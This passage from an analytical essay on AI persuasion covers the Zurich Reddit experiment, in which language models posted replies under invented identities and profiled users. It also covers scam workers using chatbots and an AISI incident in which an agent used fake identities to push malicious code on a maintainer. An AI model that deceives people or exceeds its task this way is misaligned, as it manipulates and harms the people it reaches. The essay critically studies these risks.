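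The closest evidence on whether attached people are easier to persuade is Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance, which covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Reliance was only 2.7 points higher with warm versions of the chatbot than with cold ones. It was 8.6 points higher among participants who discussed personal problems than among those who discussed politics, and this second gap widened over the month. So what people talk about may matter more for reliance than how friendly the chatbot is. People who discuss their problems with a chatbot every day also tell it a lot about themselves.

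### Undisclosed replies on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies written by language models on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum that supplied ToMAP's training topics. They were trying to persuade people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Posters on the forum give a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

The draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained to imitate comments that had won deltas.

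| Reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Imitating successful comments | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% |

The inferred traits added 1.2 percentage points. With 478 posts divided among three kinds of reply, the experiment could have missed an effect of around eight points in either direction. Still, the generic replies did so much better than ordinary comments that tailoring to the profile can't explain most of the models' success. The profile was also crude. It gave the models a person's age and politics, but they had to find the reasons for that person's opinion in the post, which the generic version also had.

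The comparison with people is less reliable. The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked the best. The human figure covers direct replies to posts. The forum's rules require these to challenge the poster's view, so they were real attempts to persuade, but few people would have drafted 16 versions first. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because the posts were later deleted. A delta shows that a reply impressed the poster, but not that the poster still thought differently a week later.

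Some replies may have succeeded because they described invented experiences. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A survivor's testimony would be much less persuasive if readers knew a model had made it up. The draft gives no separate success rate for replies without a false identity, so it's unclear how well honest replies would have done.

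The moderators' main complaint was that the researchers hadn't sought their consent beforehand, which they say they would have refused. They also say that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared that the experiment had damaged the forum, because members can no longer trust that they are debating with people.

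The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. People on this forum do ask for arguments against their views, as the researchers pointed out, but nobody asked for a stranger to profile them or invent a trauma. The moderators added that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on its members. That method isn't a full substitute, because researchers can't use a copy to test whether a new reply would change a real person's mind. The researchers could have recruited volunteers instead, though the study would have been somewhat less realistic.

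The university formally warned the lead researcher and at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Zurich's data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users.

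### Fraudsters at work, and a test that reached a stranger

Before their experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and others included managers and money launderers. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT every day to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the victim's chat history. The researchers found many interviewees through charities and survivors' networks, so the sample may not represent the whole trade.

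In these operations, the worker decides what to aim for and the model writes the message. When the worker pastes in the whole conversation, the model also has enough information to estimate the victim's state itself.

Nobody reported a system that built trust without a human worker. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, though falling prices could change that. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and building trust, the work that Gressel and colleagues' agent imitated. Senior staff take over to ask for money, because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work.

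Fraudsters also use what they learn about people to choose their victims. Workers had to find out a target's job, daily routine and investment experience within the first few conversations, and supervisors then dropped people who had little money or kept raising doubts. Experiments that assign participants at random leave out this use of inference. Even an operation that sent everyone identical messages could profit from inference by spending its time on the people most likely to pay.

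An agent can also try to manipulate someone when its assigned task has nothing to do with persuasion. In July 2026, during a hacking test at AISI, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the test ran with open internet access and some safeguards switched off, but that nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It also says that the maintainer refused and that investigators found no resulting harm.

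### Does laboratory persuasion appear at scale?

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate the political danger of chatbots, because the researchers make sure that a persuasive conversation takes place. They build on earlier work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which separates receiving a message from accepting it. Leaving aside people who never have the conversation, the average effect on a population is

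$$\text{average shift} = \Pr(\text{conversation}) \times \text{shift among those who have it}.$$

If one voter in twenty had a conversation as persuasive as the open one about basic income, the average shift across all voters would be $0.05 \times 21$, or about 1 point. Laboratory experiments measure the shift among people who have the conversation, not the share of voters who would have one.

The first factor does look small. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting and about 0.01% included requests for advice on how to vote. But these are shares of conversations, and each person has many. If a person had 65 conversations, each with a 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance of at least one would be 28%. The true share of people is probably lower, because a few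 enthusiasts account for many of the political chats, and they tend to have firm opinions. Persuasive political conversations therefore seem uncommon, but the 0.51% figure makes them look rarer than they are.

A company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, but it might get caught. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and the press soon noticed. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch subtler attempts by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers change.

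Critics of this reassuring view can reply that we know only about the influence that somebody noticed. The Zurich draft states that no forum member ever suggested that AI had written the replies. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, although Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. In the romance-baiting study, people who suspected their partner was a machine still ended up believing it was human.

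Small effects are also very hard to detect without an experiment. Even with a control group and survey answers from 2,566 people, Velez and colleagues couldn't tell a 1-point shift in support from no shift. An outside observer of a real election has no control group, so if a chatbot moved the result by a point, the observer couldn't separate its effect from those of the candidates, the news and the weather.

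This reply gives a good reason not to treat silence as proof of safety, but no reason to think that large hidden effects exist. In the best direct test of covert political persuasion, Velez and colleagues found a very small effect, even though they chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to move and paid people to keep using the chatbot. But they tested only one restrained instruction, and the participants knew that they might see persuasive material. A company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect.

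A fraudster supplies the first factor by paying for weeks of private conversation with each target, so the scarcity of openings that limited the political chatbot hardly applies. Fraud also needs far fewer successes. A campaign that wins over one voter in a thousand will rarely change an election result, but a fraudster who takes $100,000 from one target in a thousand earns an average of $100 per person contacted. Auditors also can't question a fraudster's private agent as they could a public chatbot.

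Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years through accounts linked to such scams, which gives at least a partial measure of the losses. But the trade was already huge before its workers had language models, and no published figure isolates how much the models added.
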